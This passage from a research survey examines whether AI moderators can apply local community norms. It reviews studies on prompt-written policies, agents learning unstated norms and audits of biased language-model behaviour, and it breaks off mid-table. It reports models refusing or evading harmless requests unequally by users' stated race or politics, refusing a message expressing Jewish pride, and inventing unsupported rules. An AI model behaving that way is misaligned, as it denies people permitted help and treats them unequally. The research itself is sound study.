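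OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers and organizations that buy ChatGPT for their staff to follow the consumer principles. The principle on localization also has an exception for "legal compliance". This exception is large, because a government can usually outlaw whatever it most wants to hide. The ban on eroding civic participation has no such exception. If a country outlawed criticism of its rulers, OpenAI would have to decide whether hiding that criticism merely obeyed the law or crossed a red line, and the written principles don't settle this.

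How a chatbot's content restrictions vary by country can depend on the type of product. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) described a version that OpenAI was developing with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) whose chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for government use. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

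According to Albergotti, the global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE. OpenAI planned to follow Emirati law where it prohibited certain content and to tell users that a restriction applied. This matches the February policy. The outcome would depend on users' location rather than their identity, so an Emirati and a foreigner asking the same question in Dubai would get the same notice.

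The government version is harder to reconcile with the policy. A chatbot that favoured the monarchy's political line would change the balance of the facts, which OpenAI rules out for consumer ChatGPT. But a tool for government staff probably isn't a consumer product, so the promises about objectivity and notice may not cover it. The red lines against manipulation and persecution would still apply and would rule out the worst uses, though perhaps not a slanted summary of the news. Officials might never learn what such a summary left out unless they could also use the other version.

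The details weren't final in February, and the claim about the political line came from one unnamed person's account of what the UAE hoped for. So the report is better evidence of the pressure on OpenAI than of what the company agreed to.

### Why scale favours one standard

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) helps explain why platforms mostly don't write separate rules for each culture, even though local meaning matters so much. In the summer of 2022, Blackwell ran six workshops with 33 people who worked on moderation at technology companies, universities and non-profits. Most participants were Western and highly educated, so the workshops are a better guide to how platforms operate than to how users elsewhere experience them.

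Participants wanted moderation to be both consistent and sensitive to context, but thought these aims conflicted at scale. A Twitter researcher complained that "we can't have country- or culture-specific policies", although ideas of privacy differ greatly between, say, Saudi Arabia and Finland. A volunteer moderator gave the example of the "C-word", which is unacceptable in the United States but common in Australia. Banning it imposes American manners on Australians, while allowing it exposes other users to a word that many of them regard as misogynistic.

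Automated moderation tools learn from examples that people have labelled, and people often disagree. One participant recalled that in a large dataset, about a third of the labellers disagreed even about posts rated as toxic. Tools therefore work best on content that nearly everyone condemns, and the hard cases go to human moderators, who have only seconds for each decision and may not see the surrounding conversation. Companies also want to attract as many users as possible, which discourages them from committing to any one community's values. The people who write the rules are mostly in the United States, so the single standard tends to be American.

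The work of maintaining local standards also grows faster than the number of communities. With 100 communities, a company that judged every post by its audience's norms would need 100 standards. If it also considered the speaker's community, it would have 10,000 combinations of speaker and audience. Testing each combination on 50 posts would take half a million labelled examples, and the company would soon have to repeat the work because language changes quickly.

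Blackwell concludes that "scalable governance demands uniform rules". Her participants preferred to give communities more power over their own spaces, so that speech would be judged by the norms of the space rather than by who is speaking. Some warned that this relies on unpaid volunteers, who tend to burn out while the platform keeps the profits.

### Rules written as prompts

Language models seem to offer a way around the cost. A community can write its policy in ordinary English and prompt a model to apply it to each post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, applies a developer's written policy and explains each decision. Moderators can change a rule by editing a sentence instead of retraining a classifier. Maintaining separate policies for a hundred communities could therefore cost little more than maintaining one.

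Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that this is less local than it looks. Models process prompts in order of priority, starting with those from the company that built the model. OpenAI's Model Spec puts root rules first, then OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A community that builds its moderator on an OpenAI model writes its policy at the developer's level, so the policy can override many of the model's defaults but not the root or system-level rules. This is a sensible safeguard if the community wants to organize violence, but it also means the community doesn't fully control its own moderator.

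Interpretation is a more serious problem. Even a policy that conflicts with no higher-level rule contains words like "insult", and the model has to decide what they cover. Human moderators in a community settle such questions by arguing about particular posts, and they remember the outcome. A model may instead use a generic sense of the word, as the models tested in *VASTU* did with the idea of quality.

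Suppose the first user's community bans insults, and its new AI moderator keeps removing the friendly word. The volunteers add a line to the policy allowing the word between friends. The moderator then lets through a hostile post that opens with "my friend", so they add another line. After a few months, the policy is mostly patches for one model's mistakes, and new members find it hard to read. When the community switches models, it may have to rewrite the patches. Neumann and colleagues warn that community guidelines could in this way be reduced to whatever rules the AI system can apply. They also expect volunteers to lose the judgment that comes from applying rules themselves.

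Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Human moderators also misread rules, and a tired volunteer may be less faithful to the community than a good model. The danger is greatest when a model makes nearly all the decisions and members rarely see or contest them. Neumann and colleagues recommend that models only assist human moderators, and that users be able to appeal. A community could also keep its public policy separate from the instructions it writes for the model, so members can still change the policy without thinking about the software.

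### Who decides what the local norm is

The most serious objection to local adaptation is that governments or majorities will use it to silence minorities. "Local values" often means the values of whoever is in charge, and a platform that enforces those values may remove a minority's complaints along with the majority's insults.

The conduct of some governments supports this objection. One of Blackwell's participants described governments that lied to platforms to get content removed, for instance by denying that a protest was happening. In such a country, officials would be an unreliable source on what local norms require.

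A company can be justified in blocking content in one country if it can't operate there without obeying a law against that content. Removing the content worldwide would let that government censor everyone else too. Leaving the country would avoid complicity, but local users would lose the service, including any dissidents who rely on it. Blocking the content only within the country, with a clear notice, does less damage than worldwide removal. The company should treat the law as a constraint, not as evidence of what people there think is acceptable.

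Majorities can do similar harm without help from the state. The Oversight Board's 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, considers a system in which users write notes that add context to posts. Meta publishes a note when enough people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The Board warned that this method could favour dominant groups in some countries, because it may measure only one kind of disagreement.

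Suppose 100 people rate a misleading note about an ethnic minority. Fifty support the government, 45 support the opposition and 5 belong to the minority, which neither party represents. If 40 government supporters and 36 opposition supporters call the note helpful, it appears to have bridged the country's political divide. The five people it misrepresents may all object, but they are too few to affect the result. The Board advised "extreme caution" in countries where such divisions drive political violence. It also recommended that Meta at first keep the system out of countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies.

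A uniform global rule wouldn't solve this problem, because a majority somewhere has usually shaped that rule too. American policy writers may miss an insult that every member of a small community recognizes, or ban a word that the community uses harmlessly. The objection is therefore a reason for platforms to choose carefully whom they consult.

In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) consulted 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma communities, the country's largest religious minority and largest Indigenous ethnic minority. The participants collected 132 examples of speech that disparaged their beliefs or customs, often without abusive words, and explained why each one hurt. The researchers then built a tool that finds relevant explanations and gives them to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, before it comments on a post. GPT-4's comments fitted the context better when it had the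 explanations.

The tool adapts to the people a post is about, not to its author, so a Bengali Muslim and a foreigner who mocked Hindu worship in the same words would get the same response. Only 15 people judged how useful the comments were, and their opinions differed by ethnicity. A group of 22 people also cannot speak for everyone in two large communities. Some Hindus in Bangladesh may want to criticize Hindu customs, and a moderator that treated the collected explanations as the community's settled view could silence them.

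## Whether an AI can tell which norms apply to a person

A forum that has consulted a community carefully still has to apply what it learned to individual users and posts. Before the AI moderator decides not to sanction the first of the two forum users, it has to conclude that this user belongs to the teasing community, that the community accepts the word, and that the user meant it the way the community does. Renteln proposes that courts ask nearly the same questions about a defendant who raises a cultural defense. A court can spend days hearing witnesses to answer them, but the moderator may have only a username and one sentence.

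### Attribution, identification and influence

| Step | What the moderator has to settle | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group attribution | Does this user belong to the teasing community? | The user belongs to several communities, or lies about belonging to this one |
| Norm identification | Does the community accept the word? | Members disagree, or the norm has changed |
| Influence | Did this user act under that norm? | A member uses the friendly word to wound |

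Even when a user is honest, it is hard to tell which norms apply to them, because people belong to several groups and the boundaries of those groups are unclear. A trans person told Chance and colleagues that they didn't reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged mainly to cisgender gay men. A moderator that classified this person as "LGBTQIA+" would have judged them by a norm they consider another group's.

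If the forum asks users which communities they belong to, and members get a lighter sanction, anyone who wants to insult people has a reason to claim membership. The forum could instead guess from dialect, contacts or photographs, but it would make mistakes and create a record of its users' ethnicity or sexuality. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities even to improve the detection of hate speech, because it would support surveillance. A member of a persecuted minority might well prefer an occasional wrongful suspension to a company keeping such a record.

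Whether a group's norm influenced a person is a separate question from whether the person belongs to the group, because members can act for other reasons. Someone who grew up in the teasing community may use the word to insult a rival. Another member may think the custom is cruel and never follow it. An outsider with many friends in the community may have picked up the friendly use. In each case, the moderator could know the person's group and its norm perfectly and still misjudge the person.

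Errors also accumulate across the steps. If the moderator gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in about 73% of cases (0.9³). In the other cases, it will sometimes reach the right sanction by luck, but it couldn't correctly explain the sanction to the user.

### The proposal to learn what a community sanctions

Much of the research on AI and norms concerns norm identification. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), an influential early proposal, compares the instructions that designers give an AI to a contract between an employer and a worker, since neither can cover every situation.

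One example is a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. The contract pays per box and doesn't mention vases. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, because they know other people would blame them for breaking it and might fire them. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

Designers could try to give the robot a list of norms, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right action changes if the boxes hold medical supplies that injured people urgently need, and may change again if those people believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that predicts what the surrounding community would sanction, whatever its norms are, and counts a predicted sanction against an action. Researchers now call this ability normative competence.

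The proposal is about how an AI should behave, not how it should judge other people, which limits its use for the forum. A robot that overestimates people's disapproval takes a needless detour around a vase, but a moderator that makes the same mistake wrongly suspends somebody. Communities also sanction people unjustly, for instance by shunning members who criticise their leaders. A robot can take this reaction into account without joining in, but a moderator that punished whatever the community punishes would help to shun those critics.

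### A newcomer that copied everyone's habits

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI agents can learn a norm that nobody states. Two established agents, both running OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, discussed hard multiple-choice questions with a newcomer, Google's small Gemma-3 4B. The established agents shared a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" for "therefore". If the newcomer's message broke it, they withheld their reasoning and didn't say why. The 48 norms were arbitrary so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering human customs from its training data.

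In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on the much stronger Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%.

The researchers then added a separate component that studied the transcripts and rewrote the newcomer's draft. They tried four designs, each on GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B. One design edited the draft to resemble the transcripts, and another compared messages that drew a refusal with messages that did not. The newcomer followed the norm about 69% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, and roughly 35% with either of the smaller models.

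This comparison doesn't show that an AI needs a special component to learn norms. The instructions for the added components told the model to match the other agents' style or to look for a hidden rule, but the newcomer's own instructions did neither. The simplest version may therefore have failed partly because the model didn't look for a norm. That failure is still serious, because real communities seldom announce that they have unwritten rules.

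Success also depended on superficial details. Using the design that edited drafts directly, Qwen3 8B followed a norm of opening with an invented word 62% of the time when the word was "gramblix", but less than 2% of the time when it was "zorbax".

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these too, and the versions that were best at following the real norm generally copied the most. In one case the norm required only a lightning bolt, but the component's written rule also included a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The newcomer still copied when the researchers limited it to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Preschool children in earlier experiments, by contrast, copied fewer pointless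 actions when copying had a downside.

The design that edited drafts to resemble the transcripts was more or less told to copy, so its results are weak evidence of a deeper inability. The designs told to look for what triggered refusals copied less, but they still copied. A newcomer who adds an unnecessary star does no harm, but a moderator with the same written rule would sanction people for leaving the star out.

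### Fifty invented norms in a café

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested stronger models in November 2026. Their newcomer moves around a grid laid out like a café or another public place, where it has to do something such as order at the counter and then leave. Each run has one of 50 arbitrary norms, which govern where agents may go, when they may move, what shape the queue takes, or who gets which seat or door. An agent can physically break the norm, but a red X then marks it for everyone to see. The newcomer's reward at each step is

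task reward − 20 × (1 if sanctioned, 0 if not),

and completing a goal earns 10, so one violation cancels both goals.

After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer takes tests in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in the familiar café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
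| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open models scored 3.3% or less in the familiar café. The human figure covers 25 of the norms and uses the best performer on each, so a typical person would do worse. Comparing the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. The model could follow most of the norms once it had them, so its main difficulty was discovering them. Newer models may well do better.

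The models learned mostly from their own punishments. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped the idea only after it was penalised itself. This weakness matters more for a moderator than for a newcomer. Communities don't usually punish a moderator for using a word wrongly, so it has to learn their norms by watching what happens to other people. The mistake is also worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol invented a norm of segregation that no one in the café followed.

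The results on copying are more encouraging than those of Wynn and colleagues. The researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of them. These norms were already easy for the model, but the result suggests that indiscriminate copying may be partly a weakness of small models.

### Following a norm and judging others by it

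A newcomer can follow a norm without knowing what the norm is, because it only needs to find one permitted way of acting. To judge other people, it needs to know whether each thing they might do is permitted. The café has three exits, on the left, on the right and at the bottom. Suppose the norm forbids only the left door, and the newcomer wrongly concludes that everyone must leave by the right one. It would never break the norm itself, but as a moderator it would punish everyone who left by the bottom door.

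A model that follows a group's norms well may still be bad at judging whether others have broken them. Li and colleagues broke each model's final description of the norm into separate rules and found that 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were unsupported additions, such as areas to keep out of. It still got the best score, since a newcomer can usually avoid a few extra squares without failing its task. If it had been enforcing those rules, it would have punished agents who had done nothing wrong.

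A model can also get better at judging whether others follow a norm without getting better at following it. When Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, to say whether another agent's move broke the norm, its accuracy on unfamiliar norms rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its success rate as a newcomer stayed at 0%. Training it on both judging others and choosing its own moves raised that rate to 13.7%. The 0% partly reflects the small model's difficulty getting around the café at all, not only a failure to apply what it had learned about norms. Still, a company can't test how well a model moderates by checking how well it behaves as a guest, or the other way round.

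Even 79.9% accuracy would be far too low for a moderator. The test contained equal numbers of violations and permitted moves, but most posts on a forum break no rule. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts break a rule, and the moderator judges 80% of each kind correctly. It catches 40 violations but also flags 190 posts that break no rule, which is more than four in five of the posts it flags.

These scores don't test whether an AI can work out which group someone belongs to. Some of NormGym's norms depend on groups. For example, orange agents must leave by the left door and green agents by the bottom door. But every agent wears its group's colour on its shirt and can't lie about it.

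### Written rules and enforced rules

Real communities often publish rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes norms easy to identify, using comments from 97 Reddit communities. Moderators had removed about half of the comments. The paper measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system catches most of the removed comments and wrongly flags few others.

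| System | All 97 communities | Fantasy football |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given the community's name | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| ChatGPT, also given its official rules | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Small model trained on the community's own removals | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The official rules helped in some communities but not on average. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because most removals are for things ChatGPT already recognises as unacceptable, such as abuse and spam, and because the official rules often omit the criteria behind the rest. In a politics community, for instance, the word "Russian" strongly predicted removal because users were accusing one another of being Russian spies.

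The removals date from 2016 and 2017, and a current model would probably do better than the version of ChatGPT in the study. But no model can learn from the rules what the moderators left out of them. Past sanctions are better evidence, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would expect, but they show what the moderators enforced, and ordinary members may have disagreed with many of the removals. They also show the norms of a venue, while the teasing community may have no moderators and leave no record of its norm about the word.

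Opinion surveys ask a group's members directly, but averaging their answers can hide disagreement. If half a country thinks divorce is always justifiable and half thinks it never is, the average is the same as in a country where everyone is undecided. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with each country's average survey answers, and acknowledged that averaging can obscure minority views. The models understated the differences between countries, but the models tested were small and mostly old, such as GPT-2, so the finding is weak evidence about current systems.

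### When members disagree

Chance and colleagues' April 2026 study of reclaimed slurs found mainly that annotators disagreed with one another. The annotators judged whether each use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether a moderation system should report the post. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect, was at most 0.33 on every question for all three words. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a post by a member of the annotators' own community.

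Some of this disagreement was about facts rather than norms. Annotators had no training for the task and saw only the text of each post, without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. They might have agreed about the word if they had known what the author was talking about.

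The agreement score can also be low when people mostly agree. Suppose two annotators each want to report 95 posts out of 100, and they spare different posts. They agree on 90 posts, but the score is about −0.05 because two people who nearly always say "report" would agree about as often by chance. The study found a similar score, −0.06, for whether to report the n-word when an outsider uses it. Both people interviewed about that word thought only members of the community should say it. So the community may have a fairly clear norm for outsiders and none for its own members, who are the people a group-relative rule is supposed to help.

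The seven interviews suggest that much of the remaining disagreement was real. People's views depended on their age, where they grew up and how others had used the word against them. More context would settle what a post meant, but it wouldn't make these people agree about whether the word is acceptable. A moderator should be able to conclude that the community has no shared norm for such words.

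Automated moderation matched the annotators' answers poorly. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's "identity attack" score for each post, which rates how likely the post is to attack people for who they are, with the share of annotators who would report the post.

| Word | Average gap if the author is a member | Average gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
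| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective API reads only the text, so it gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. No single score could have matched the annotators on the n-word, because they wanted different decisions for Black and non-Black authors. Its scores for that word were much closer to the answers about non-Black authors, so its mistakes mainly affected Black users. For the f-word, the tool was equally far from both sets of answers, so knowing the author's identity wouldn't have been enough to correct it. It scored one post about smoking as an attack, apparently because the word is also British slang for a cigarette.

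### Fewer mistakes and less equal treatment

Suppose 1,000 people on the forum send the word to someone. Of these, 300 belong to the teasing community, and 240 of them mean it kindly. The other 60 members mean harm, and so do all 700 outsiders. The forum's aim is to sanction everyone who means harm and nobody else.

If the moderator sanctions all 1,000 people, it wrongs the 240 friendly members. Suppose it instead adopts a group-relative rule that excuses anyone it takes for a member, and it identifies members and outsiders correctly 90% of the time, whether or not they meant harm. It mistakes 30 members for outsiders and sanctions them, including 24 who were friendly. It excuses the other 270 members, including 54 who meant harm, and 70 outsiders it mistakes for members. In total, the rule wrongly sanctions 24 people and wrongly excuses 124.

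The last column below shows results for a moderator that ignores group membership and judges from the conversation what each person meant. It is right 85% of the time for every kind of user.

| | Sanction everyone | Group-relative rule | Judge each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly sanctioned | 240 | 24 | 36 |
| Wrongly excused | 0 | 124 | 114 |
| All mistakes | 240 | 148 | 150 |
| Harmful members who escape | 0% | 90% | 15% |
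| Harmful outsiders who escape | 0% | 10% | 15% |

Sanctioning everyone wrongs only speakers. The group-relative rule makes far fewer mistakes, but it also fails the people who received the 124 real insults it excuses. Because it avoids 216 wrongful sanctions, it does less harm overall only if wrongly excusing someone is less than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly sanctioning someone.

It also treats equally guilty people very unequally. A member who means harm has a 90% chance of escaping sanction, while an outsider who means the same harm has a 10% chance. Audits of unequal refusals look for this kind of gap. Judging each message avoids the gap and produces almost the same number of mistakes.

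The 24 friendly members whom the rule wrongly sanctions will probably be people whose group the moderator finds hard to identify, such as members with one parent from outside the community or members who write in standard English. The forum would then protect the people who best fit a stereotype of the group.

The problem is worse for small communities. If the teasing community had only 50 members among the 1,000 speakers, a moderator with the same accuracy would recognise 45 of them and mistake 95 outsiders for members, so about two-thirds of the people it excused would be outsiders.

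More accurate attribution would reduce the number of mistakes without making the treatment more equal. If *a* is the share of people whose membership the moderator gets right, then in the original example

wrongly sanctioned = 240(1 − *a*),

wrongly excused = 60*a* + 700(1 − *a*).

The total is 940 − 880*a*, so the rule makes fewer mistakes than sanctioning everyone when *a* is above about 80%. With perfect attribution, only 60 mistakes remain, but they are all the members who meant harm. Each of them goes unsanctioned, while every outsider who meant harm is sanctioned. If those members mostly insult people from their own community, the rule fails to protect the people it was meant to respect.

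## Unequal sanctions measured in AI systems

The moderator in that example and its escape rates of 90% and 10% were invented. Researchers measure real gaps by sending a language model the same request many times and changing only a cue to someone's group, such as a name, a dialect or a line of biography. If the responses differ by more than chance would explain, the cue must have caused the difference.

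The cue may concern the person asking or the people the request is about. A user gap is a difference in how a system treats the people it answers or judges. A target gap is a difference in how well it protects the people a request could hurt. A chatbot that writes insults about French people but not about Mexicans has a target gap, even if it gives every user the same text.

Group-relative sanctioning could justify a gap in how a system treats two groups of users only if the groups have different norms about the act and the system is more lenient to the group that permits it. Almost none of the gaps below meet both conditions.

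### Users who state who they are

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some versions the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others he said nothing about himself, but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. This produced over 24,000 responses.

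Of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. It refused far less often when the user's dialect was the only clue to his identity.

Only 38 of these 1,743 refusals were explicit, and the user who said he was white received more of those than anyone else. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, but the user still has to ask again or give up.

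Gemma evaded 630 requests from the user who said he was Black, 116 in African American English, and 95 in standard English with no biography. Leaving out the biography therefore seems to account for most of the drop, although Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect itself makes the model more compliant. Dialect may also have some effect, since Singaporean English drew only 16 evasions.

Adaptation to group norms can't explain this gap, because no norm among Black Americans forbids finishing a sentence about politics. The model also treated the user differently when he mentioned his race, although mentioning it doesn't change his community's norms.

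Some newer models show larger gaps when users state their politics. For *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,700 user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. After each biography, they put the same election-survey questions to the model, asking it to rate a position on a five-point scale. The table gives the share of questions that each of three models refused at the first attempt.

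| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user | Neutral user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (superseded) | 34.6% | 21.2% | 33.3% |

GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of questions, and none of the five attributes changed its refusal rate by more than 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also had no large gap in refusals, but it often gave an overview of the issue without a rating. Even after repeated attempts, 47% of conservative users' questions had no usable rating, compared with 37% of liberal users', so whether Gemini has a gap depends on whether an overview counts as declining to answer.

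The racial gaps had no consistent direction. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users most often, at 22.0%. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users 43% of the time and every other group between 25% and 31% of the time.

Haiku refused most often on abortion. Any good reason a model may have for not taking sides on abortion with a partisan applies equally to liberals and conservatives, and no conservative norm forbids asking the question. When the models did answer, their answers shifted towards the user's stated politics. The average difference between answers to liberal and conservative users was about 0.6 points for Haiku and 0.7 for GPT-6 Luna. Haiku refused conservatives more often than liberals, even though it tailored the answers it did give them to their opinions.

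### Why some audits find nothing

Recent audits that signal identity only through names have found much less unequal treatment. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models assessed job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, and the two groups' chances of being shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first among four candidates helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic difference did.

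Every model ranked four identical files equally when they appeared side by side under different names. But when asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the comparison among files of varying quality, and only 2% of answers then mentioned a fairness test. They still found no significant difference between names, so the models' equal treatment wasn't just a response to being tested.

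*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a similar result. Across six medical cases, four open-weight models showed no racial or sex difference that remained after statistical correction. The one apparent pattern came from a single name, so an audit that used only that name to represent its group would have wrongly reported a racial gap.

These results are compatible with the gaps in refusals. A name is a weaker cue than "I'm Black", and a model that scores applicants fairly may still refuse users unequally. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that some bias tests discard refusals before scoring the remaining answers. These tests can't detect unequal refusals. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 users from one group and 5 of 100 from another, but answers everyone else equally well. A test that scores only the answers will report no gap.

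### Sentences and verdicts

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked 16 models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases. They started from 1,100 real court documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out cases where the fact was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case, and ended up with 177,100 versions.

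Even with the models' randomness turned down to its minimum, changing one of these facts altered the sentence in over 15% of cases on average. Some of those changes had no consistent direction. To look for systematic bias, Hu and colleagues tested the effects of 96 changes on each model. At a significance threshold of 0.1, chance alone would make about

96 × 0.1 ≈ 10

of them look significant. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at this setting had more significant effects than chance could plausibly produce.

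Many of the biases matched those researchers had found in human courts. Where sex affected a model's sentences, women generally received shorter ones. China's household registration system classes people as rural or urban, and where this status affected a model's sentences, rural defendants tended to receive longer ones. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased, probably because they had learned the courts' prejudices along with their rules. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and on average their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years, so these biases may differ in size in current systems.

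The longer rural sentences would count as group-relative sanctioning only if rural people themselves condemned these crimes more severely than city people do, and the study gives no evidence that they do. The models adapted to Chinese practice only in the sense that they copied the courts' harsher treatment of rural defendants.

An AI juror's verdict can also depend on the politics assigned to the juror. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 leading models play jurors of different political outlooks in controversial American criminal cases, and collected 432,000 decisions. Wu kept the base case the same and varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement. The juror's ideology strongly affected the severity of the verdict, so the enforcer's norms influenced the outcome, whatever the defendant's community thought of the act.

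### Moral judgments in nine languages

Differences between languages are easier to defend as adaptation. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six leading models to rate the acceptability of various acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. Some acts, such as paying a bribe or evading tax, may seem more excusable where the state is corrupt. If speakers of a language write about bribery as more excusable, a model could learn that norm from their text and judge bribery more leniently in that language.

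There is weak evidence that ratings differ more between languages for institutional acts than for private matters such as deceiving a friend. In the first experiment, which collected 48,128 ratings, the questions described the institutional setting openly, and ratings of institutional acts differed between languages no more than ratings of private matters. In a second experiment with vaguer stories, they differed more for institutional acts, but the planned main comparison, between vague and open wording, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

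The disagreement also did not reliably follow conditions in the countries concerned. For every pair of languages, Powdthavee compared the gap in ratings with the gap between their countries on corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. The correlation was 0.16 and not significant. A clearer relationship appeared only without Chinese, which Powdthavee excluded after looking at the data.

Stronger evidence still wouldn't fully justify different responses. People who have to pay bribes may hate bribery, so a corrupt state is poor evidence of a permissive norm. A user's language is also a poor guide to their community. An Indian user who writes in English and a neighbour who writes in Hindi may have the same norms but get different judgments from an AI system, and neither would know why.

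### Gaps in how well models protect targets

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 group names into 800 requests for demeaning text, which gave 32,800 prompts. They sent these to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded.

| Attribute | Most often protected by a refusal | Least often protected |
|---|---|---|
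| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |

Unlike the other models, GPT-4o showed no significant differences by gender. When a request named people with both a well-protected and a poorly protected identity, the models generally refused about as often as for the well-protected identity alone.

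The norms of the person asking can't explain this gap, because the prompts never mentioned who was asking. Someone could defend the gap by arguing that abuse may do more damage to a group that already faces hostility. That is a reason to take particular care over requests about transgender people, but not a reason to write the abuse about French people, who have no norm that welcomes it.

Safeguards meant to protect groups can also make models refuse too much. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both wrongful refusals and harmful answers in 21 models, many of them small or old. The two rates were almost unrelated across models, so a model that refuses often isn't necessarily safe. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. Airavata, an Indian model, gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hostile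 prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model.

Comparisons like these can mislead if a test contains more hostile prompts about one group than another, much as raw sentencing gaps can mislead when one group has more prior convictions. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts. The correction was small, reaching about 2 percentage points in one model.

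Overprotecting a group can lead a model to treat users from that group worse, because people often write about their own group. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a message whose author only expressed pride in being Jewish. The refusal was meant to protect Jewish people from abuse, but it denied a response to a Jewish user.

### Agents that copy favouritism

In Chen's October 2026 experiments, AI agents treated others unequally because they had seen their group do so. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each agent belonged to one of two teams with arbitrary names. After reading a history of ten earlier rounds, it divided ten points among itself, a teammate and a member of the other team. Team names alone had only a modest effect, typically about 2 points, when the points an agent gave away came out of its own share.

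To find out what made the difference, Chen wrote some of the histories. In one, each team favoured itself, in another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own team favoured the other side. The table gives the points for the teammate minus the points for the outsider, so a positive number means favouritism towards the teammate.

| Model | Teams favour themselves | Even splits | Own team favours outsiders |
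|---|---|---|---|
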